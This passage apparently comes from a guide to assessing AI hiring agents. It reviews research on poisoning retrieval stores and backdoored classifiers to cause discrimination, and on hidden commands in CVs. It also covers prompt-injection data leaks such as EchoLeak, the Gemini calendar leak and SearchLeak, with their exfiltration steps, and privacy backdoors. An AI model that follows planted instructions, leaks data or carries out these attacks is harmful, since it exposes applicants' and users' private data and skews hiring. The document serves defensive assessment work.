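An attack can lead to discrimination in three ways. An attacker may want to harm a group, for example by planting documents that portray women as poor supervisors. More commonly, an applicant attacks the system just to get the job, and somebody else loses an interview as a result. An employer that tries to catch such applicants may also reject honest people, and its mistakes may affect some groups more than others.

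### Attacks aimed at a group

*Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted documents in a retrieval store can make a model's answers more prejudiced. It used questions about gender and disability from BBQ, a test of social bias. For each question, such as who performs well in maths, the model chooses a member of a protected group, someone outside that group, or "can't be determined". The planted documents looked credible and cited invented studies. The attack also altered the search index to rank these documents higher, and turned the model's biased answers into new documents for the store.

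Before the attack, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose men and women equally often on gender questions about positive qualities. Afterward, it chose the man in 80% of its answers and the woman in about 7%. The paper's fairness score fell from 1 (completely fair) to 0.294, on a scale where 0 is extremely unfair. The percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so they probably come from only about 15 questions, and a few different answers would change them a lot.

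Attacks that required less access did less damage. On the same questions, an attack that only added misleading documents reduced the score to 0.876, and one that hid instructions in documents reduced it to 0.565. A past applicant whose CV is in the employer's store can do either, but cannot alter the search index. Tran and colleagues also describe BiasRAG, a retriever backdoor that links certain questions to a chosen group and to biased ideas about it.

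Backdoors can also target a group. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) poisoned text classifiers so that a trigger worked mainly in texts about one group. In one experiment, they altered 15% of the training data for a classifier that detects abusive comments. When the trigger was present, the classifier marked 91.1% of comments about Jewish topics as harmless, compared with 21.8% of other comments. Without the trigger, its accuracy was 88.4%, close to the unpoisoned version's 89.3%, and accuracy differed between the groups by only about three percentage points.

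A fairness audit would therefore pass this classifier unless the test material happened to contain the trigger. Two backdoor detection tools did little better, with one finding six of 50 poisoned classifiers and the other nine. In hiring, the trigger would have to appear in the CVs of the people it is meant to harm, who would not knowingly add it. But an attacker might get it into a popular CV template or the wording of an application form.

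Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attacked simpler classifiers that make predictions from tables of data. A recruitment agent might use one as a tool for scoring applicants. Their attack adds records in which the outcome matches the person's gender, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. They measured the gap in favourable predictions between groups A and B:

gap = |P(favourable | A) − P(favourable | B)|

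In tests of four types of classifier on data about credit, drug use and reoffending, adding as many poisoned records as there were clean ones widened the gap by 11 to 79 percentage points.

At such a high dose, the attack reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points, although the paper describes it as preserving overall performance. The smallest loss of accuracy came with the smallest increase in the gap. An employer that monitors accuracy would notice most of these attacks. An older attack, tested for comparison, may be harder to notice. On the credit data, it widened one classifier's gap by 37 points but reduced accuracy by only 6.5 points, a loss that an employer could easily blame on something else.

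Other experiments planted bias in models that write text. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest model builder who makes a model write positively or negatively about a topic, such as a politician. Negative bias was easier to plant than positive. The study did not test protected groups, but the same method might work on a nationality or a religion. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) poisoned models that write summaries so that, for example, they portrayed men as leaders more often. The attack was designed to leave the facts and tone unchanged, so a recruiter reading a single summary would be unlikely to notice it.

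All of these results come from laboratories. There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone using data poisoning or prompt injection to make a deployed agent discriminate against a protected group. This is weak reassurance, because few employers would think to look for such an attack. But an assessor with limited time should probably start with the text that applicants already hide in their CVs.

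### Hidden text in real CVs

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The CVs date from 2019 to 2025, and the company had removed names and contact details. The main detector looks for text that a human reader would not see, such as white letters on a white page. A language model then judges whether someone hid the text to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

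This figure could be too high or too low, although the researchers call it a lower bound. They estimated from manual checks that about 14% of the CVs flagged by the main detector were false positives. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 CVs that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among unflagged CVs, so the detectors may have missed more CVs with hidden text than they caught.

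Over 90% of the flagged CVs contained no command. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, and some hid invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. The study counts all of this as prompt injection, although hiding skills an applicant really has is closer to the old trick of stuffing a web page with keywords. Applicants were already doing it in 2019, before employers commonly used language models to screen CVs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords remain popular because many systems match skills against the job requirements before a model evaluates the whole CV.

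The study's percentages imply that about 140 of the CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden command. An employer with 10,000 applications could therefore expect about 100 with hidden text but about seven with a hidden command. Seven is far fewer than the 100 assumed in the earlier example of repeated attacks.

According to the paper's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the paper's data are less clear. In the CV set covering the longest period, the share with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The estimated number of manipulated CVs in the company's matching system still grew, because the total number of CVs grew faster than the share fell.

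The study also compares groups of applicants by education, experience, seniority and region. In the more recent set of CVs:

- The rate was 1.26% among people with a master's degree and 1.07% among those with a bachelor's degree.
- It was 1.29% for Asia, 1.23% for Europe and 1.01% for North America.
- People with 15 to 20 years of experience had the highest rate of any experience group, at 1.40%, while those with more than 20 years were at about 0.8%.

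These differences are small, and some rest on very few cases. The low rate for people with doctorates, for example, comes from seven CVs in one set and five in the other. An employer that checked Asian applicants more closely because of these figures would treat them all with suspicion, though about 99% had hidden nothing. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the results this way.

The study has no data on gender, race or disability, so it cannot show whether men hide text more often than women. It also has no data on who got an interview. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether injected text changes a ranking.

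### When a weaker candidate overtakes a stronger one

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, matched 1,000 real LinkedIn profiles with real job postings and asked models to rate each candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the rating by at least one level, and some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. A higher rating does not necessarily harm anyone, because an employer may have room for every strong match, whereas in a ranking one candidate can move up only if another moves down.

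*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings directly. Two models ranked pools of 10 invented applicants for an IT support job. Either all the applicants in a pool had five years of experience, the minimum for the job, or half had five years and half had ten. The researchers added one sentence to a single CV, either praising the candidate or instructing the model to rate the candidate above everyone else, and ran each experiment 100 times.

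| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained among equal candidates | Average places gained by a weaker candidate in a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Command | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Command | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The paper concludes that a weaker candidate can occasionally overtake a stronger one, but this seems to understate how well commands worked on DeepSeek. If the model normally puts the five more experienced candidates first, the weaker ones start in sixth to tenth place, or eighth on average. The command could then raise them by at most seven places on average, and it raised them by 6.5. It must usually have lifted the weaker candidate above nearly all the stronger ones.

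The praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the command improved a weaker candidate's position in 45.6% of rounds. An employer using this model might therefore see nothing wrong in one ranking and a serious error in the next.

The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same trick. With DeepSeek and equal candidates, it almost disappeared once about 80% of the CVs contained the added sentence. This could still harm the honest minority. If eight of ten equal candidates add the sentence and all finish above the other two, the eight rise by an average of one place, because they are mostly competing with one another, while the two honest candidates fall by an average of four. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on people who added nothing, so an assessor should measure it.

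These experiments used one job, small pools and two models that are no longer among the strongest. Real candidates also differ in far more than years of experience. The results show that a single sentence can change who gets an interview, but not how often this happens to real applicants.

An applicant who loses an interview this way has suffered an injustice, but not necessarily discrimination. It becomes discrimination if the losses fall disproportionately on a protected group. This could happen if people learn the trick from friends or paid advisers and some groups have less access to either. It could also happen if the same sentence helps a man's CV more than a woman's, which none of these studies tested.

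### Honest applicants flagged as cheats

An employer worried about hidden text may buy a detector. Whether this makes hiring fairer depends heavily on how many honest applicants the detector flags, because honest applicants far outnumber those who hide text.

Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt injection detectors on 10,000 of the real CVs, of which 100 were manipulated. One of them, DataSentinel, had a recall of 87%, meaning that it flagged 87% of the manipulated CVs. Its precision, the share of flagged CVs that really were manipulated, was 0.9%. The number of honest applicants it flagged follows from these two figures:

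- 87% of 100 manipulated CVs = 87 correctly flagged
- 87 ÷ 0.009 = about 9,670 flagged in total
- 9,670 − 87 = about 9,580 honest applicants flagged, out of 9,900

An employer that automatically rejected every flagged CV would turn away about 97% of its honest applicants. The detector performed slightly worse than chance, since a flagged CV had a 0.9% probability of being manipulated, compared with 1% for a CV picked at random.

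The other two detectors instead missed most of the manipulated CVs. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 manipulated CVs and wrongly flagged about five honest ones, while PromptGuard found five and wrongly flagged about six. Both look mainly for commands, which few of these CVs contained.

Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many honest applicants. If it had the same 87% recall but flagged only 1% of honest CVs, then among 10,000 applications, 100 of them manipulated, it would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag 99. More than half of the applicants it flagged would be honest. An assessor who hears that a detector is "99% accurate" should therefore ask how many honest applicants it would flag in a year.

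The detectors that Zhang and colleagues designed for CVs did far better. The main one wrongly flagged an estimated 18 honest applicants in every 10,000 CVs. The second, which compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it, wrongly flagged about seven. The researchers checked 100 of the CVs that both detectors flagged, and all 100 had been flagged correctly. Requiring both to agree would have missed about 29% of the manipulated CVs that at least one detector found, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is accusing innocent people. The company that supplied the CVs employs one of the researchers and uses both detectors in its products, so an employer should still test them on its own applications.

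The mistakes may also affect some applicants more than others. Many of the main detector's false alarms came from decorative text, unusual headers and fragments left by document converters. An applicant who uses a free converter may therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged than one who pays for a professional CV. Disabled applicants might also be wrongly flagged, because documents prepared for screen readers can contain text that does not appear on the page. The study did not measure either possibility, but an employer could do so by running honest CVs made with different software through the detector.

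Defences inside the model can do similar harm. Mu and colleagues found that adding protective instructions to the prompt reduced attacks by 10.1% but raised false rejections by 12.5%. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% and raised false rejections by 10.4%. A deployer that reported only the reduction in attacks would leave out the harm to qualified people who were wrongly rejected.

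*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) treats wrongly flagging a real candidate as a harm in itself. The open-source tool it presents flagged no clean CVs in its own test, but that test used 104 invented documents and a simulated screening model. Real CVs are likely to contain more of the accidental oddities that cause false flags. A flag should therefore prompt a person to review the CV, and the applicant should have a chance to explain.

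### Hidden text as self-defence

Some people see hidden text as a reasonable response to an unfair system. Applicants usually cannot choose whether an employer uses an AI tool, inspect how it works or correct its mistakes. If the tool is biased against them, hidden text in their own CV may be their only way to influence it.

*Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions* (Glazko and Mankoff, 2025) makes this argument for people whom AI systems describe without their involvement. Glazko and Mankoff tested it on a photo of an autistic, non-binary colleague, with the colleague's permission. Three AI tools described the photo and then wrote a story, a professional biography and an introduction about the person. Without added text, the tools mostly described the person as a woman and never mentioned autism.

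The researchers then placed black text about the person's pronouns and autism on the dark jacket in the photo. A short version worked in almost every case, although one tool sometimes mixed up the pronouns. GPT-4o ignored a longer version. Some of the new descriptions replaced one problem with another by giving the person a stereotyped career, such as "diversity and inclusion consultant". The demonstration used only one photo, so it cannot show how well the method works for other people or identities.

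The photo is also much easier to defend than a CV that orders the agent to rank its author first. People have a strong claim to decide how others describe their gender or disability, and nobody else lost anything when the tool got the pronouns right. An applicant has no such claim to first place, and taking it pushes another applicant down. Under Zhang, Bertran and colleagues' test from the previous section, planted text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no right to make.

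Some cases fall in between. Suppose an applicant has a two-year gap in their work history because they were ill, and hides a request not to count it against them. The applicant is asking for fair treatment, and a good recruiter might have agreed if asked openly. Rejecting this person for cheating could make the original unfairness worse.

Hidden text is, however, a poor general remedy for biased hiring. It helps only applicants who know about it, its benefits shrink as others copy it, and employers may reject anyone they catch using it. Applicants also cannot easily tell which way a model is biased. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while every newer model showed either no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

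Employers can remove much of the justification for hiding text in a CV by telling applicants that they use an agent, giving them an open way to explain unusual circumstances, and having a person review contested decisions. These measures would also help applicants who would never think of hiding text.

### Comparing groups with and without an attack

To find out whether an attack causes discrimination, an assessor can compare how often the agent shortlists two groups, first without the attack and then with it. The effect of the attack is the change in the gap:

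effect = (A − B with the attack) − (A − B without the attack)

A and B are the percentages of each group that the agent shortlists. The groups need to be equally qualified, so the assessor writes CVs in matched pairs that differ only in a detail suggesting group membership, such as a first name. Researchers developed this method to study human employers, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied it to language models, using 24,024 pairs for each model. The assessor should also try less direct signals, such as a foreign diploma or a career break.

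The runs without an attack are essential because agents can treat groups differently even when nobody has attacked them. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) changed only the demographic details in questions to small language models that used a retrieval store. In 28.5% of 2,100 pairs of questions, the change affected whether the retrieved material was toxic, and up to a third of the final answers changed in sentiment. An attack can also cancel out an existing bias by chance, which makes the result under attack look fair.

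This invented example for the recruitment agent uses 400 CVs from each group in each condition. In the attacked runs, a copy of the retrieval store contains planted documents that disparage female supervisors. The last column shows runs without an attack, in which the employer has switched on a detector that removes suspicious CVs.

| | No attack, no detector | Attack, no detector | No attack, detector on |
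|---|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| Women shortlisted | 48% | 36% | 43% |
| Gap | 2 points | 16 points | 6 points |
| Change in the gap | – | +14 points | +4 points |

The attack widened the gap by 14 points. With 400 CVs in each cell, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 4 and 24 points. That is enough to conclude that the attack harms women. With 50 CVs per cell, the margin would be about 27 points, and the assessor could not draw that conclusion.

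The detector seems to have widened the gap by four points, but this is well within the margin of error. To measure an effect that small, the assessor would need about 2,400 CVs from each group in each condition. A smaller test that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the detector is fair, so the assessor should report the margin of error alongside the result.

These margins assume that the result for one test CV does not affect the result for another. If the agent shortlists exactly five people, that assumption fails whenever two test CVs are in the same pool. The assessor can avoid this by placing each test CV in a separate pool of ordinary applicants. The two pools for a matched pair should contain the same applicants in the same order.

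To test the effect of an applicant seeking a private advantage, the assessor adds hidden text to one CV in a pool, reruns the ranking and records who drops out of the top five. Repeating this over many pools shows whether the displaced applicants tend to belong to the same group. The assessor should also add the same text to men's and women's CVs in turn, to see whether it helps one group more. Most hidden text in real CVs lists skills and experience, so the tests should include these as well as commands.

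If the agent writes summaries for recruiters as well as shortlisting applicants, the assessor should also compare the words it uses for each group, as *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* does. Two equally qualified applicants may both be shortlisted, but if the agent's summaries call one a leader and the other a supportive colleague, the recruiter may still favour the first.

The test can also miss a backdoor like the one in *BadFair*, so the test material should include the employer's real application forms, its job advertisements and common CV templates.

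Once the agent is in service, the employer can compare its decisions about real applicants in the same way, but the results will be harder to interpret because real groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for. Many employers also do not know their applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. Applicants should be free to withhold this information, and the employer should store any answers where the recruitment agent cannot read them. Otherwise, the agent could use the answers to discriminate, and an attacker would have more data to steal.

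## Assessing privacy loss when an agent is made to leak

A recruitment agent could treat every group of applicants equally and still send their CVs to a stranger. An assessor can judge much of the risk of such a leak before running any attacks, by looking at what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### The three conditions for a leak

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that combines three things, according to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025):

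- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker controls
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data

A hiring agent can leak applicants' personal data to an attacker only if it can access other people's data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data outside the employer's systems. If it can open only the attacker's own CV, it has nobody else's data to send. If it reads only text written by trusted staff, it never receives the attacker's instructions. If it has no outward channel, it might follow those instructions and collect 40 home addresses, but the addresses would stay inside the employer's systems.

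If an agent has memory, the assessor has to check the three conditions across all sessions that share it. Suppose the agent reads CVs on Monday with no outward channel, and on Tuesday it sends emails without reading any CVs. Each session looks safe on its own, but a note planted on Monday could be in the context on Tuesday, along with details of Monday's applicants.

In recruitment, the CVs are both the private data and the untrusted text, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other. That leaves the outward channel, which Willison considers generally the easiest to remove. Removing it does not stop the injection, so hidden text in a CV could still raise the applicant's ranking.

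### Outward channels that are easy to miss

The recruitment agent can leak data through its email tool and, less obviously, through the software that displays its answers. When a browser loads an image in an answer, it sends a request to the server at the image's address, and the server can record the whole address. If the agent has written an applicant's phone number into that address, whoever runs the server now has the number.

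The table shows some less obvious channels from cases that Willison has collected.

| Channel | How the data gets out | Product and date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears | Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 |
| Web search | The search query contains the data | Notion, September 2025 |
| Approved online service | The agent uploads files to the attacker's account on that service | Claude Cowork, January 2026 |
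| Email to the user's own inbox | The user opens the email, which loads images from outside | Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 |
| Links on a web page | The agent spells out the data through the links it chooses to open | Claude, July 2026 |

Some of these products already limited which websites the software could contact. Salesforce's list of approved sites included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account.

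In the Claude case from July 2026, a stricter rule allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. The exception was that Claude could also open links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul used this exception to obtain the user's name, home city and employer, by building a website whose links let Claude spell out answers letter by letter. Anthropic then removed the exception.

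Link previews can carry data both to and from an agent. If an agent posts a link in a chat, the chat program may fetch the page to show its title, and that request sends any data in the link's address to the page's server. If someone sends the agent a link, the agent's software may automatically fetch the page's title and description and add them to the agent's context. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call an attack through this text "implicit prompt injection".

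In 480 trials, a user asked an agent to summarise a malicious web page while the agent's context also contained sensitive data. The agent leaked the data in about 89% of trials. Safety checks on the agent's output missed 95% of these leaks.

The agent used a small model with 7 billion parameters, so the 89% figure may not apply to today's leading models. The user also asked for the page in every trial, so the experiment did not test links that nobody had asked the agent to open. But output checks can miss a concealed attack on a model of any size.

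Lan and colleagues also split the sensitive data across several requests. This reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got the data past simple filters. An assessor should therefore record the network traffic and combine the contents of all the requests in a run. Network controls, such as a list of approved domains, worked considerably better in these tests than protective instructions in the prompt.

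### Three leaks in widely used products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak this material. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

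1. The attacker sends an employee an email that never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection detector does not flag it. The email covers many subjects that employees ask about, which makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the planted text and writes the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image. The address is in a format that Microsoft's link filter does not recognise.
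4. The browser loads the image through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and that service passes the request to the attacker's server.

The planted text also made Copilot leave the email out of its answer's references. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) make clear in *EchoLeak* that the employee still has to use Copilot.

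It is unclear whether employers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page from the same team, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external emails. An employer that relies on such a setting should test it.

The second leak involved Google's assistant Gemini, which can read and edit a user's calendar. The security company Miggo sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked whether they were free on a certain day, Gemini summarised that day's meetings, including private ones, and saved the summary in a new calendar event. It then told the user the time was free. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event, so the data got out without a request to any outside website. Google already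 had a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but the instructions resembled an ordinary user request. The report came out on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

The third leak, in June 2026, again involved Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that also contained the attacker's instructions. Clicking the link opened Copilot's search page and submitted the instructions as if the user had typed them. Copilot then searched the user's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image before then. The instructions that Varonis published take only the title of an email, though a title can contain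 a security code for logging in to another account. The table lists more data because it covers everything that Copilot could search for that user.

| | EchoLeak | Gemini calendar leak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | Anything in Copilot's context, including emails, files and chat history | A summary of one day's meetings | Emails, security codes, calendar entries and company files |
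| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Ask Gemini about their schedule | Click on one link |
| Known victims | None, according to Microsoft | None reported | None reported |
| Fix | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure | Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw | Microsoft patched it as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical |

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both ended with a Microsoft service on the approved list fetching an outside address for the attacker. The service was part of Teams in EchoLeak and Bing's image search in SearchLeak, which came a year after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. An assessor should therefore ask whether any approved service can fetch an address that somebody else supplies.

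### Demonstrations and real victims

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but the term refers to the product being in real use and doesn't imply that there were real victims. Researchers found all three flaws and tested them on their own accounts. Microsoft holds the records that would show whether criminals used EchoLeak before the researchers did, but it has an interest in saying that nobody did. In all three cases, the people whose details were in the emails or meetings could not have noticed a leak themselves.

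In an older experiment that also used test data, described in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Computer Use agent credit card details and an address, and set up a website for a refrigerator that did not exist. When the agent reached the website through a post on the discussion site Reddit, it handed over the data in 10 out of 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the website's address directly, the attack failed all 10 times, so testers who skipped the Reddit post would have concluded that the agent was safe.

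*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a developer's agent was making ordinary queries to Alibaba Cloud when the service began returning error messages that contained instructions for AI agents. The instructions were to provide the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The developer noticed and supplied nothing.

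Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, and described it as a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. However, the developer also received the text in response to a single request. The company promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. This was a real attempt to extract data from a customer's agent, but there is no evidence that any agent returned the data, and the company has not said whether it received any. An assessor should therefore treat responses as untrusted text even when they come from a well-known supplier.

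More ordinary security failures have certainly exposed people's private AI conversations. Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity* (2026) cites research by the security company Koi on browser extensions that recorded eight million people's AI prompts and the responses. The extensions' maker advertised many of them as offering "AI protection" and shared the records with data brokers. An employer that worries only about prompt injection could easily overlook an extension like this on a recruiter's computer.

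### Poisoning that exposes training data

A poisoned model can leak data without any planted text in its context. The backdoor in the *SilentCall* experiments, for example, sends out a user's passwords once the system date reaches a chosen year. Blocking such an agent from sending data out would help, but keeping untrusted text away from it would not.

Poisoning can also expose the data a model has learned from. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat them. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes this more likely. The attacker knows roughly what the private data will look like and plants a few dozen harmless-looking sentences of the same kind in the training data. The model learns to memorise details that appear in this pattern. After it trains on a real person's details,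 the attacker can enter the beginning of the pattern and get the model to complete it with those details. The attack recovered secrets such as credit card numbers more than 10% of the time, and in some settings up to 50%.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (*Truth Serum*, 2022) studied a less direct leak, in which the attacker learns whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The attacker plants copies of the record with the wrong label. The genuine record then stands out as an exception, and a model trained on it responds to it differently from one that was not. By poisoning less than 0.1% of the data, they made such attacks 10 to 100 times more effective. Learning only that a record was in the data can harm the person. If an employer trained a model on applicants who had asked for disability adjustments, the attacker would learn that the person had asked for one.

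An attacker can also tamper with a model directly and publish it for others to download. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered models so that fine-tuning stored individual training examples in particular parameters. Anyone who obtained the fine-tuned model could reconstruct those examples.

These experiments used older and mostly smaller models than today's, and they do not show how often such attacks would succeed against a current one. But an employer can easily remove names and contact details from its hiring records before fine-tuning a model on them, and avoid fine-tuning models from unknown publishers on personal data.

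### People for whom a leak is dangerous

For most job applicants, a leaked CV means unwanted calls or a risk of fraud, but for some people a single leaked detail could lead to arrest or violence. A journalist's calendar can reveal a confidential source even if it doesn't record what the two discussed. A human rights defender's emails may contain travel plans, and an asylum seeker's file may contain an address that the government they fled would want.

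Aid recipients have little choice about handing over their data, since refusing could mean going without food or shelter. *Buyer beware*, research that Access Now published in March 2026, warns that AI tools are entering humanitarian organisations without procurement checks, which creates new risks for the organisations and the communities they serve. If an aid organisation does not know that an AI tool reads its list of recipients, it cannot assess what the tool might leak.

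Encryption protects these people less once an agent is involved, because the agent works with the decrypted messages, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Access Now quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who calls agents' total access to people's systems and data the "root permission problem".

The person at risk may not be the one who installed the agent. A source who sends a journalist an encrypted message cannot tell whether an agent will read it. An assessor should therefore ask whose data passes through the agent and what could happen to the most vulnerable of those people, rather than to the average applicant or typical user.

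### Restricting access or improving the design

Campaigners argue that agents should have much less access to people's data. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group, warns that an agent "compromises anyone who contacts the person who installs it". The group is particularly concerned about activists and immigrants under government surveillance, and advises anyone who communicates with people at such risk to avoid agents. It says it would accept a private agent.

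Access Now wants governments to require companies to put security and human rights first, especially when public money pays for the system. It also recommends encrypted assistants such as Confer and MapleAI, which could keep a user's conversations hidden from the company that runs the service but would not by themselves stop prompt injection.

The case for safer design is that people find agents useful and that developers can block leaks without removing all access to data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to eligible ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Willison approves of the design because it enforces the limits with fixed rules, which an attacker cannot override with persuasive text. But he points out that the mode's existence implies weaker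 protection in the default settings.

Anthropic has published stronger results for auto mode, in which its coding agent Claude Code decides which actions are safe without asking the user each time. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its 2026 models. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so about 4% of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the task.

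Asking the user to approve each action is a poor alternative. In another Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's actions one by one, and the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, which still lets through about one in nine.

Safer design has made some agents harder to exploit, but it mostly protects people who can choose their settings. OpenAI's head of security describes Lockdown Mode as a tool for users at elevated risk, such as those who handle sensitive data. A journalist's source can't turn it on and has to rely on the journalist to do so. For data that could get someone killed or deported, the campaigners' position seems stronger, because an agent cannot leak data it never had access to. But an employer can reasonably use an agent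 on a folder of job applications if the employer limits what each run can read and send.

### Counting the applicants that one run could expose

To check the recruitment agent, an assessor follows the applicants' data from where the agent reads it to everywhere it could go. The email tool needs particular care because the attacker in this case is an applicant, so a rule allowing emails only to applicants would still let the agent email the attacker. It is safer for ordinary code to send a fixed invitation in which the agent can choose only the recipient and the time. Calendar invitations need the same limits because applicants can read the description. The recruiter's screen should not load outside images or link previews in the agent's answers.

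The assessor can then test these limits with two invented CVs. One contains a made-up phone number, and the other contains a harmless planted request to include that number in an interview invitation. The assessor searches outgoing emails, calendar entries and network traffic for all or part of the number.

The next step is to count the people whose data a successful attack could expose. Suppose 40 people apply for the warehouse job and the twelfth CV contains planted text. When the agent reads it, the first 11 CVs are still in the context, and each names two referees. The agent has also retrieved passages about 45 past applicants. With its tools, the agent can open the CVs of all 600 current applicants for any of the employer's jobs and search files on 8,000 past applicants. The table leaves out the attacker and the attacker's referees, and assumes that nobody appears twice.

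| People exposed | Already in the context | Within reach of the agent's tools | Within reach after two restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other current applicants | 11 | 599 | 39 |
| Their referees | 22 | 1,198 | 78 |
| Past applicants | 45 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 9,797 | 117 |

The last column assumes that the agent can open only the folder for the job in question, and that the employer has removed everything from the old files that could identify a past applicant. These two restrictions reduce the number of people whose data the agent can access by almost 99%. The employer could also have the agent score each CV in a separate session, with no shared memory and no access to other files, and use ordinary code to sort the scores. The agent would then have no other applicant's data to leak, even if it followed the planted text.

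The figure of 9,797 is an upper limit, because a single run is unlikely to open every file. After a real attack, the employer might find from the logs that the agent had sent out data about only 20 people. Without logs, the employer could not rule out any of the 9,797 and would have to decide whether to warn them all. Data protection law governs the duty to report a leak.

Everyone counts equally in the total, but one of the 78 people whose data is in the agent's context might be hiding from a violent former partner, and the employer is unlikely to know which one. The agent does not need a home address to judge whether someone can supervise a warehouse, so the employer can ask for addresses on a separate form that the agent never reads and tell applicants to leave them off their CVs.

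## Assessing unsafe actions and who bears the harm

As well as leaking data, a hijacked agent can pay a bill, delete a file, cancel an order or open a window. An assessor has to work out which of these acts a particular agent can carry out, who each one would harm, and whether anyone could remedy the harm.

### When a wrong output becomes a harmful act

Suppose hidden text makes the recruitment agent's model write that a well-qualified applicant should be rejected. The applicant is not yet harmed if the words only appear on a recruiter's screen, but is harmed if the software turns them into a rejection email. Whether a wrong output does harm depends largely on what the agent is permitted to do, whether the action can be reversed, and whether anyone checks it first.

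**Permissions.** Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint found 10 malicious texts on live websites aimed at AI agents. A security researcher at the company says that the impact grows with the agent's privileges and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. This rule is sensible for payments and deletions. It works less well for omissions, such as the missing deadline email, because an agent needs no permission to leave something out.

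The assessor should judge whether an unsafe action is reversible from the position of the person harmed, and ask how long that person has before the damage becomes permanent. An employer can restore a deleted CV from a backup in minutes, but the restored file won't help the applicant if the employer has already filled the post.

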